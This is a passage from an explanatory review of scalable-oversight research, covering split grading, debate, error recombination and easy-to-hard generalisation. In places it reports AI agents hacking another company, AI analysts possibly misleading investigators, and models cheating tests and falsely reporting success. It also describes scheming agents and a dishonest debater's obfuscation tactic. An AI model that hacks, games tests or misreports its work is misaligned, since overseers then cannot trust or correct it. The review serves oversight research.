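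### When people can grade only short pieces

The debate results count human judgements, assuming that a person can make each one. In *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Yan and Lipton (2024) assume a limit on how much a person can read. In their model, a high-level policy sets goals and low-level policies carry them out. People can reliably grade a sequence of goals or the work on one goal, but not the whole output.

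One example is an argumentative essay. Suppose it has 10 arguments of 200 words each. The high-level policy chooses the arguments, and the low-level policies write them out. A person can grade an outline of 10 points or a passage of 200 words, but the complete essay of 2,000 words is too long to grade.

Yan and Lipton prove that if people rate the short passages with numbers, those ratings are enough. The developer can add them up to score the high-level policy's choices, so nobody has to grade the outline. The ratings need to include a large bonus for reaching the goal. Otherwise, a low-level policy could earn a high score for an elegant passage that makes a different argument and leaves the next passage with nothing to build on.

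The algorithm's average shortfall from the best available policy shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds of human feedback. The bound on this shortfall also grows with the number of kinds of subtask, so the guarantee is stronger for tasks whose parts are similar, as the levels of the book summarisation tree were.

When people give comparisons instead of ratings, as in ordinary RLHF, judging the short passages may not be enough. Comparing two versions of the same argument shows which is better written, but not whether the essay should make that argument or a different one. People may therefore also have to compare outlines, taking into account how well the current low-level policies would carry them out. Yan and Lipton analyse two ways of asking for these comparisons. The one that demands more thought from the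 person needs fewer comparisons, so counting judgements alone would understate the effort it takes.

The proofs assume that the developer knows how to choose good goals that the low-level policies can reach, and the learned policy can only be as good as those goals allow. Writers have long experience with outlines for essays, but a new kind of research may have no established outline.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

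Even a short question may need more expertise than any one person has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who cannot identify a patient's disease but can rule out heart disease. The paper's method uses many such partial judgements to estimate how often a model is right.

The method applies to multiple-choice questions with $K$ options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the developer picks one of the specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option. If $q$ is the share of the "no" cases in which the model avoided the option that the specialist ruled out, its estimated accuracy is

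$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

Suppose there are four options and the model chooses the ruled-out one in 10% of these cases. A wrong answer has a one in three chance of being the option the specialist happened to rule out, so the model must be wrong about 30% of the time. The formula gives the corresponding accuracy of 70%, since $3 \times 0.9 - 2 = 0.7$.

Each "no" carries less information than a correct answer, so the developer needs more of them. To match the precision of one ordinary label, the number required is

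$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

where $A$ is the model's true accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, this is 3.9, and with ten options it is 12.4. If ruling out an option takes a specialist five minutes, the method saves time in the four-option case only when establishing the correct diagnosis would take more than about 19 minutes of specialists' time. This slightly understates its value, because about a quarter of the specialists will say "yes" and provide an ordinary label.

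The specialist must be chosen at random. If specialists could pick their own cases, they might rule out mainly obviously wrong options, which a model would rarely choose, and the estimate would be too high. Specialists also have to be right about their own fields. Even then, the result is an average over many questions and doesn't identify which of the model's answers are wrong. It can still guide improvement, and Yin and colleagues used it successfully to choose between versions of an AI agent system. But the method needs a fixed list of options, which a contract or a research report doesn't have.

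### Asking users small questions before the work starts

Users often know what they want but lack the time or technical knowledge to specify it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a system that asks users a tree of small questions. If someone wants to build a recipe-sharing platform, for example, the system divides the project into areas such as core functions, business rules and visual design, and asks the user to select or rank options in each. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know. After each area, the system summarises their preferences and revises the remaining questions. After the last question, it passes the preferences to another model, which writes a detailed requirements document.

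The researchers tested this on 37 website projects, with a language model playing the user. A second model judged what share of the user's hidden requirements each document met.

| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The paper's headline 54% improvement is Gemini's relative gain over free conversation. Gemini's gain over asking no questions was 19%, and Claude gained only about two percentage points. Free conversation did worse than no conversation for two of the three models, so the structure of the questions mattered.

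Simulated users don't get tired or bored, so these results are weak evidence of how long people would keep answering carefully. The researchers also hired one non-expert, who worked through 10 cases with GPT-5. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but one participant isn't enough to measure how much users differ.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the questioning model to make better use of the user's attention. One reward penalised it for questions to which the simulated user replied "don't care". This raised the average score from 52.7% to 53.6%, and adding rewards based on the hidden requirements raised it to 55.9%. The number of exchanges with the user also fell during training.

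This approach adds many short judgements to the cost formula but no expert wages. Users can answer "don't know" instead of guessing at questions beyond their expertise. However, an early misunderstanding can affect every later question, and Zhou and colleagues warn that the system may settle on the wrong goal. They do not recommend the approach for safety-critical work. A person still has to check whether the finished website does what the document requires.

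### When the assistants cost more than the people

In the contract example, running the assistant accounted for $20 of the $420 total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the opposite situation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how AI agents at OpenAI came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

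If each transcript had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading all of them at 250 words a minute would take about 65,000 hours. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had AI agents do most of the reading. They used roughly $400,000 in model calls, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI had to raise their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. Even at $200 an hour and 10 hours a day, the three investigators' time over six days would cost $36,000, less than a tenth of the value of the model calls.

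The analysis was unreliable despite its cost. METR found that its AI analysts had much worse judgement than human researchers. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took a long time to notice some of the errors. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it.

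The investigators checked the analysts' work where they could, but it ran to well over a thousand pages and was often hard to follow without the surrounding context. Narrow factual questions were easier to check. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators developed a way to estimate them and tested it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they looked for the action that had sent each of 100 randomly sampled messages. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

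METR had no similar test for the analysts' explanations of why an agent acted as it did, and had to include some without reading enough of the transcript to verify them. It believes that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that people could not have completed a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

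## Combining the partial judgements, and how errors add up

Small judgements are easier to make, but someone still has to combine them into one overall verdict, a step called recombination. Whether many fairly reliable judgements make a reliable verdict depends on the rule that combines them and on whether the graders' mistakes are related.

### The same graders under different rules

Suppose a contract has 200 clauses, and people judge each one correctly 99% of the time, making their mistakes independently. The chance that all 200 judgements are correct is

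$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

If one rejected clause is enough to reject the contract, people will reject 87% of sound contracts. To have a 95% chance of making no mistake on a contract, they could get only about one in 3,900 judgements wrong.

The same rule is good at stopping bad contracts. A contract with one bad clause passes only if the graders miss that clause and raise no false alarm about the other 199, which happens about one time in 740. A sound contract is 99 times as likely to pass, so training on these verdicts would still push a policy toward sound contracts, but the policy would be rewarded for only about one sound contract in seven.

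Averaging has the opposite weakness. If the score is the share of 200 clauses that pass, two mistaken judgements change it by at most one percentage point. But a clause that would ruin the client changes it by only half a point, so its effect on the score can't be told apart from that of a mistaken judgement.

Another option is to have three people judge each clause and take the majority verdict. That verdict is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong about the same clause, so the chance that all 200 verdicts are correct rises from 13% to 94%. Voting works this well only if the three people's mistakes are independent.

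### Errors that pass from level to level

In a tree with several levels, graders also inherit mistakes from below. Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next model. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let $e_k$ be the share of wrong judgements at level $k$:

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + b$$

$b$ is the error rate graders would have even with perfect help, and $a$ measures how strongly errors carry over from one level to the next. If $a$ is 0.5, an error rate of 10% at one level adds 5 percentage points at the next. The table assumes that $b$ is 2% and that no errors carry over into the lowest level.

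| $a$ | Level 1 | Level 5 | Level 10 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 3.9% | 4.0% | Settles at 4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 8.2% | 13% | Settles at 20% |
| 1.0 | 2% | 10% | 20% | Keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 2% | 15% | 52% | Grows faster and faster |

When $a$ is below 1, the error settles at $b/(1-a)$. Otherwise it grows until the judgements are worthless. The model is only an illustration, since in practice $a$ and $b$ would vary between levels and kinds of mistake.

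Leike and colleagues suggest two measures that would lower $a$. They propose using an ensemble of assistants, so that a plot hole missing from one summary may appear in another, and training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If these agents catch 60% of the errors before they reach the next level, $a$ falls from 0.9 to 0.36, and the long-run error falls from 20% to about 3%.

Letting graders return to the source would also help them catch errors like the imagined marriage proposal in the book summarisation experiment.

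Leike and colleagues argue that if the errors stay bounded, one could show that the whole hierarchy is aligned by an argument like mathematical induction. People check the first agent, and each trustworthy agent then helps produce the next. The argument fails if each agent is even slightly less trustworthy than the last and nothing corrects the loss.

### Judgements that share a mistake

Suppose graders want to know whether a company told its regulator about a chemical leak, and four memos say that it did. Each memo is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. If the four writers found out separately, these ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1, so a claim that started at even odds becomes 98.8% likely to be true. If all four writers copied the same email, the combined ratio is only 3 to 1, which makes the claim 75% likely.

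Splitting the grading can hide this problem. Four people who each assess one memo may all do so correctly, but none of them will notice that the memos share a source.

Graders can share a source of error too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, their number of effective votes is

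$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\phi}$$

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding any number of similar models would raise that to only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent. Better vote weighting closed at most 11% of that gap. The best single model did as well as the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

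People's errors were less alike, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on this and two similar datasets. But people also decided which answers were correct, so a mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, found that the votes of 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new prompt helped less than adding a new family. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

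In both studies, the models judged the same items, whereas the graders of a split task judge different parts. The graders' errors may be less correlated, but a widespread misconception about disclosure law could still affect the judgement of every clause that mentions disclosure.

Correlated errors do the most harm when the parts are supposed to back one another up. When every part has to be right, correlation can help. If the mistakes in the 200-clause contract always occurred together, all the judgements would be right 99% of the time, instead of 13%, and all would be wrong the other 1%.

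### Safety assessments built from many studies

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this concern to a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work.

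Their first objection to splitting up the assessment is that some parts will still require contested judgements. One part might be to judge how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new agent. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong judgement could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment. Recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification all assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly.

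The other objection is that the probabilities from each part of the assessment are hard to combine because their uncertainties are correlated. For example, ten papers might each suggest that the new agent is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong, even though each paper correctly reported its own uncertainty.

Such connections can be hard to find. For example, three studies can depend on one another as a group even when every pair looks independent. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, the conclusions of every paper that assumed agents could not do this all fail at once. Picking out a few key papers makes the judgements easier to combine, but people then have to trust whoever picked the papers.

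Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot satisfactorily recombine parts like these. They concede that splitting is still useful when each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but leave open how often this is true in safety research. Their argument is about assessments that rest on many uncertain studies, so it applies much less to a program with a single bug that anyone can confirm. They also discuss training on easier substitute tasks, which has its own problems.

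The paper is conceptual, but it proposes ways to test its argument. Researchers could take tasks with complicated correlations that experts can grade and non-experts cannot, and measure how much each oversight method helps the non-experts. They could also test whether agents accurately predict sets of related events, which requires combining correlated evidence. In a third test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help.

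Another proposal would reduce the amount of evidence to combine. An agent would write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original papers from these studies alone, and its success would measure how much of the original findings the new studies had preserved.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate and critic methods rely on a model to point people to the part that is wrong. This fails if the model knows that the whole is wrong but cannot tell where. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how often this happened in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

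They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can show that the number is not prime by using a test that does not find its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater cannot say which without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable amount of time.

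A dishonest debater can build similar arguments for any false claim $F$. They choose a statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true and assert two things:

- $A$ is true.
- If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Since $F$ is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. If $A$ is true, the second is false, and otherwise the first is. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, with a new statement that nobody is sure about. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 pieces, of which one is false. A judge who checks pieces at random needs to check 973 of them for a 95% chance of finding the false one.

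The judge cannot reject arguments just for being long, because many correct arguments are also long and need every piece to be true. A dishonest opponent can say that a correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and an honest opponent would say the same about a false one. Barnes and Christiano began writing out two honest arguments about physics, and each was less than halfway done after about 30 statements. To side with the honest debater on a single statement, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they think is probably unreasonable.

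Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA-2048 example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether they exist. They saw no such gap in difficulty in the physics arguments. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their experiments show that the tactic can work, but not how often it would defeat a well-prepared opponent.

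They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many flaws. A reply under their post extends the problem to iterated amplification, where a model might split a question into parts it cannot answer. People could not tell this from a good split without working through the whole tree. Critics in recursive reward modelling face the same difficulty when they detect a flaw they cannot name, as OpenAI's early critique models did.

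### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer, and a second model, the estimator, estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim in question.
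2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false parts. Together, these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. The prover gains points if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
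5. The prover chooses a part to examine next, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that part. At the last level, a person's judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probability.

Suppose an argument needs all ten of its parts to be true, but one is false and neither model knows which. The estimator can assign each part a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance, because exactly one part is false and each is equally likely to be it. If the prover claims that 90% is too low for some part and a person judges that part, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw neither model can locate.

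An honest prover also has to be able to win, and for this Brown-Cohen and colleagues need an assumption about the argument. They call a way of splitting a claim $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part has at most a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong,

$$P(\text{the combined answer is wrong}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

This has to hold even if the errors are correlated in the most damaging way. The number $\rho$ is Li and colleagues' measure of fragility. It is 4 if two thirds of studies support a claim that needs a majority, and 100 if a claim needs all of its 100 parts to be true.

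Without stability, a dishonest estimator could say that one of 100 true parts is false, without saying which. It would then rate each part 99% likely, only one percentage point too low, but rate the whole claim as certainly false. The prover could gain very little by correcting any single part. The points at stake therefore grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so that an honest prover's gain when the estimator is finally caught outweighs all earlier losses.

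Stability also limits how fast errors can grow from level to level. In the worst case, $\rho$ plays the role of $a$ in the simple model above. $\rho$ is at least 1 whenever the parts can change the answer, so combining judgements cannot by itself guarantee that errors shrink. Errors shrink only if they are at least partly independent or something corrects them. If 66 of 99 studies are favourable and each has a 10% chance of being misjudged, independent errors would almost never reverse the majority, but errors that occur together could reverse it almost 40% of the time.

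The assumption affects how useful the method is, but not its safety. If an argument is correct but unstable, the prover loses, because the method cannot distinguish it from a false one. This excludes many mathematical proofs, where one bad step ruins the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proofs that a computer can check for those parts, and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

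The estimator partly answers the objection about correlation, because it gives a probability to every combination of true and false parts and so can represent two studies failing together. But ten parts have 1,024 combinations, and 50 parts have about a million billion. In the published bound, the estimator's computation grows even faster, by a factor of 8 for each extra part. The method also assumes a fixed rule that turns true and false parts into an answer. A safety assessment built from dozens of loosely related studies has no such rule, so the objection still applies to it.

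Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee good results only on average over many questions, and they leave systematic human errors to future work. They also report that an early version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and that they have since corrected it. Li and colleagues' random-checking protocol covers the same stable problems but gives a guarantee for each question. It also makes honesty the best strategy whatever the other model does. In the earlier protocol, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, which makes training harder.

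Experiments have been less encouraging than the proofs. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on long reading tasks with checkable answers. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory, they describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Whether people can work in small, isolated pieces

All these methods depend on people being able to judge a piece without seeing the whole, which the research organisation Ought tested directly. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, who can each delegate in the same way. Ought studied which problems such a group could solve if nobody in it knew the big picture.

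For its early experiments, Ought (2018) built a web app called Mosaic, in which people answered questions by splitting them into smaller ones. Another app, Relay, dropped this structure to see how people taking turns at mathematical programming puzzles would divide the work themselves. In the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a participant recalls that one puzzle needed a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. A commenter also points out that a single experiment of this kind cannot settle the larger question.

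Ought (2020) then tested split grading on claims about film reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert chose quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim counted as false. The researchers collected 2,722 judgements.

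| | Claim alone | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 28 of 51 | 33 of 51 | 34 of 49 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |

The judges could therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones without reading the review. But adding a level of subclaims made almost no difference. The researchers had also chosen the rule for combining judgements separately for each column, after seeing the results. Rejecting every claim would have given 26 correct verdicts out of 51. With three other settings, accuracy for the deepest arguments ranged from 55% to 67%, because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

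Under one of those settings, the method accepted only half of the true claims. The arguments averaged about four steps, so this is roughly the rate expected if judges accepted each valid step 85% of the time, independently of the other steps. The compounding of errors in the 200-clause contract example therefore already matters with four steps.

Judges failed to notice missing evidence for eight of the nine false claims that the method accepted under that setting. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but the signs were too scattered for any short quotation to convey. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a paragraph could praise a film without any single sentence doing so.

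Ought's experiments show that isolated judgements carry some information, and that the method is fragile even for short arguments. They do not show whether it works on material too hard for one person, since anyone could have read a whole review in about four minutes. Mosaic and Relay did not support automation, so people had to do every step, and Ought could not test the trees of thousands of small tasks that the theory relies on.

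## Whether the training carries over to harder tasks and stronger models

People who grade small pieces of work see only a fraction of what a model will do, so split grading is useful only if its effects carry over to work that nobody graded. This could happen in three ways. In part-to-whole generalisation, paralegals grade single clauses and the policy learns to write sound contracts. In easy-to-hard generalisation, lawyers grade short leases and the policy learns to write merger agreements. In the third case, the task and the lawyers stay the same, but the developer replaces the policy with a far more capable one. The capability gap between the lawyers and the policy then grows, and the same supervision may or may not still work.

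Evidence that the training carries over to harder tasks is only weak evidence that it carries over to stronger models, and vice versa. A policy that learned from short leases may write long ones well, but a more capable successor may still find and exploit a weakness in the graders.

### From parts to the whole

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, a workshop paper, state the part-to-whole hypothesis explicitly. They suppose that if a model solves the parts of a task in line with human values, its complete solutions will be in line with them too, even though nobody gives feedback on complete solutions. Their proposed training method depends on this:

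1. A model called the planner splits a hard task into subtasks.
2. A second model, about as capable as a person and trained on human feedback, solves each subtask and judges the result.
3. The planner combines the partial solutions into a complete one.
4. An automatic check tests whether the complete solution is correct.
5. Developers train the planner by reinforcement learning on the result of the check plus the sum of the judge's scores.

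The planner receives human feedback only through the second model, which developers would keep retraining as people's values change. Mai and colleagues present this as an advantage over recursive reward modelling. They say that method removes people after the first round, but in the 2018 proposal for it, people give feedback in every round.

One example is an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. Its three subtasks are to ask a guest which restaurants they like, find one that everybody likes, and book a table. Under a sensible plan, the agent asks all the guests, finds a restaurant they all like, and books once. Under a bad plan, it books every restaurant that each guest names and then looks for one they all like. With six guests who name three restaurants each, the bad plan results in 18 bookings.

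The judge's scores for the three subtasks are the same under both plans. The automatic check also passes both plans if it tests only whether the group has a table somewhere everyone likes. Because step 5 sums the scores, the planner can also get a higher reward by splitting a task into more subtasks, as long as the scores are positive.

Mai and colleagues hope that the planner will infer the intention behind feedback on the parts and apply it when combining the parts. They ran no experiment and say how far this holds is an empirical question. Existing evidence is mixed. In the book summarisation experiment, where every level involved similar work, training on the first subtree carried over to whole books. But training on medical rubrics made answers worse overall, even though they met more of the criteria.

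To test the hypothesis, Mai and colleagues suggest sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on a task that is beyond them and experts then grade the outcome. A researcher could train three copies of a planner: one on correctness alone, one that also gets non-experts' feedback on the parts, and one that gets experts' feedback on complete solutions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts then find harmful side effects in 20%, 11% and 5% of the planners' solutions, respectively. Feedback on the parts would have lowered the rate by 9 percentage points, which is 60% of the 15-point reduction from feedback on complete solutions.

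The paper also suggests ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold, each of which has a cost:

- **Restrict how the planner may combine parts.** A ban on loops inside other loops would have prevented the 18 bookings, but it would also rule out some harmless plans, such as comparing every guest's list with every restaurant's opening hours.
- **Keep subtasks close to the limit of what a person can judge.** If the pieces are too small, the difficult reasoning moves into the combination, which nobody grades. This conflicts with the wish to make each judgement as quick and cheap as possible.
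- **Have a model summarise the complete solution for the judge.** The judge could then object to 18 bookings, provided that the summary mentions them.

### From easier problems to harder ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether a reward model trained on easy mathematics problems can grade solutions to hard ones. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. The training data included solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5, to simulate problems nobody could solve.

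The researchers first trained policies to imitate solutions to the easy problems. They then trained reward models to judge the steps of such solutions. They used the reward models to choose among many solutions from a policy and to reward a policy during reinforcement learning. The table gives the best results on 500 test problems from all five levels.

| Policy | Levels with human supervision | How it answered | Correct |
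|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, imitation | 1–3 | One solution | 30.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, imitation | 1–5 | One solution | 31.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with the reward model | 1–3 | One solution | 34.0% |
| 34 billion parameters, imitation | 1–3 | Majority of 256 solutions | 46.0% |
| 34 billion parameters, imitation | 1–5 | Majority of 256 solutions | 46.4% |
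| 34 billion parameters, imitation | 1–3 | Reward model's scores for 1,024 solutions | 52.5% |

The smaller policy did better with a reward model trained only on easy problems than it did by imitating solutions at every level or through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers at every level. The last row benefits from four times as many solutions as the two above it, but when Sun and colleagues compared the methods with equal numbers of solutions, the reward models still improved on a majority vote, especially on the hard problems. The overall scores reflect performance on hard problems less than they seem to, since about 45% of MATH consists of levels 1 to 3.

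Sun and colleagues start from the idea that evaluating a solution is easier than producing one. To solve a hard problem, a policy has to find a whole sequence of steps that no easy problem required. The reward model only has to judge whether each step is right, and many steps in a hard solution, such as expanding a bracket, also occur in easy ones. The reward model can also make many mistakes and still be useful. If a policy solves a problem in one attempt out of 20, then 1,024 attempts contain about 50 correct solutions, and the reward model only has to rank enough of these above the incorrect ones. If the policy never succeeds, even a perfect reward model can't select a correct solution.

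The table shows that a reward model trained on easy problems helps on hard ones. It does not quite establish that reward models carry over better than policies do, because policies that imitated only easy solutions scored at most 3.2 points lower than those that imitated solutions at every level. Lightman and colleagues' step-level grader also carried over, keeping its advantage on unfamiliar exam questions. In both cases, people could have graded the test problems, and the models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics.

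### What counts as harder

Later results for policies are less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of questions by how thousands of language models had answered them. They used the same formula that reward models use for preferences, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty replacing the scores of the two responses.

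One study sorted six sets of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training carried over less well as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes a trained model did worse on a distant group than before any training. This happened whether the models were trained on easier questions and tested on harder ones or the reverse.

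Earlier studies disagreed, as Kordi and colleagues recount. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data on hard questions, while Pikus and colleagues found in 2025 that the hardest data worked best. Part of the weakness in the new results may come from the small groups, since one set has only 756 questions, or about 76 per group. Kordi and colleagues also trained policies by imitation and did not test reward models, so their results do not contradict those of Sun and colleagues. The results are still a warning for a developer who hopes that a policy will learn hard tasks from easy examples alone.

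In the same study, people and models also found different questions hard. In MATH, the number of reasoning steps in a solution had almost no correlation with difficulty for models (−0.08). In GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the correlation was 0.49. A developer therefore can't assume that tasks people find easy are also easy for the policy. How hard an output is to *grade* matters most for supervision, and neither measure captures that directly.

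Transfer seems more likely when a harder task needs more steps of the same kind. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three rotations could then solve some cubes scrambled with four or five. The harder cubes allowed the same moves, and a program could check the result.

Honest behaviour also has to carry over, and it may not, even when skill does. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from earlier in 2026 on two models given coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A model can usually succeed without cheating on tasks it is able to do, so good behaviour on those tasks is weak evidence of how it will behave on tasks it can't do.

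Geoffrey Irving describes another failure in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, Google DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote horribly racist poems. The interviewer objected that Sparrow was much weaker than today's models. Irving agreed that better models may generalise better, but said that Claude Fable had recently mistaken a question about a rental contract for something like a cyberattack.

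### Why a frozen reward model fails as the policy changes

Training also creates a transfer problem even when the task stays the same. A reward model learns from the initial policy's outputs, but as the policy changes, it has to score outputs unlike those. Its mistakes about rare outputs hardly mattered at first, but training favours high-scoring outputs, so the policy shifts towards those that the reward model overrates.

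*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard training may never reach the best policy for this reason, even with unlimited data from the starting policy. The paper proposes to reuse the old judgements but give each output $y$ a new weight:

$$w(y) = \frac{\text{probability of } y \text{ under the current policy}}{\text{probability of } y \text{ under the starting policy}}$$

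Suppose 1% of the first contracts had a very long section of definitions, and 40% of the current policy's contracts do. On average, the old judgements about such contracts now count 40 times as much, and those about other contracts count about 0.6 times as much. Retraining the reward model with these weights makes it fit the current policy's outputs. In the paper's experiments, repeating this during training led to better policies without any new human judgements.

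The weights can't supply information that the old judgements lack. If only 100 of the 10,000 contracts people graded at the start had long definitions, and those 100 now make up 40% of the total weight, a few careless judgements among them could mislead the policy. If none of the graded contracts had long definitions, no weighting would help, and people would have to grade new outputs.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the effect of alternating between retraining the reward model on new feedback and training the policy again. Its experiments used AlpacaFarm, a test environment with simulated human feedback. Over successive rounds, the policy exploited the reward model's peculiarities less, but each round brought a smaller improvement. Restarting every round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far training could go. Policies that started from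 other points often failed to recover from damage done in the early rounds, so a developer can't count on later feedback to make up for a poor first reward model.

New comparisons take more time and money when the outputs are harder to judge. In the book summarisation experiment, comparisons for short passages took 1.8 minutes on average. At that rate, 5,000 take 150 hours. If each comparison instead takes half an hour of an experienced lawyer's time at $200 an hour, a round of 5,000 costs $500,000. Recursive reward modelling needs new comparisons at every level, because the assistants at each level change too. Three levels and four rounds would need 12 sets of comparisons, or 1,800 hours even at 1.8 minutes each.

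New judgements also fix only the flaws that graders can see. Irving gives an analogy from Go in the 80,000 Hours interview. A program that trains long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, but it becomes a bad player and loses badly to a strong one. New comparisons from graders who have not improved are like more games against the same opponent.

### Checking transfer on work that nobody can grade

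All of this evidence comes from tasks with known answers. A method may work on those tasks but fail on the ones it is meant for, and nobody could tell. Bowkis and colleagues raise this objection about AI agents that do safety research. People's judgement of some research is systematically wrong, so training agents on human approval would teach them the same mistakes. Developers could instead train agents on easier substitutes, such as judging studies whose conclusions later experiments settled. They would then have to predict how the agents behave on open questions, since they can't measure it. Most sciences correct such errors over time, but deploying a dangerous system based on a wrong prediction may leave no opportunity to correct the mistake.

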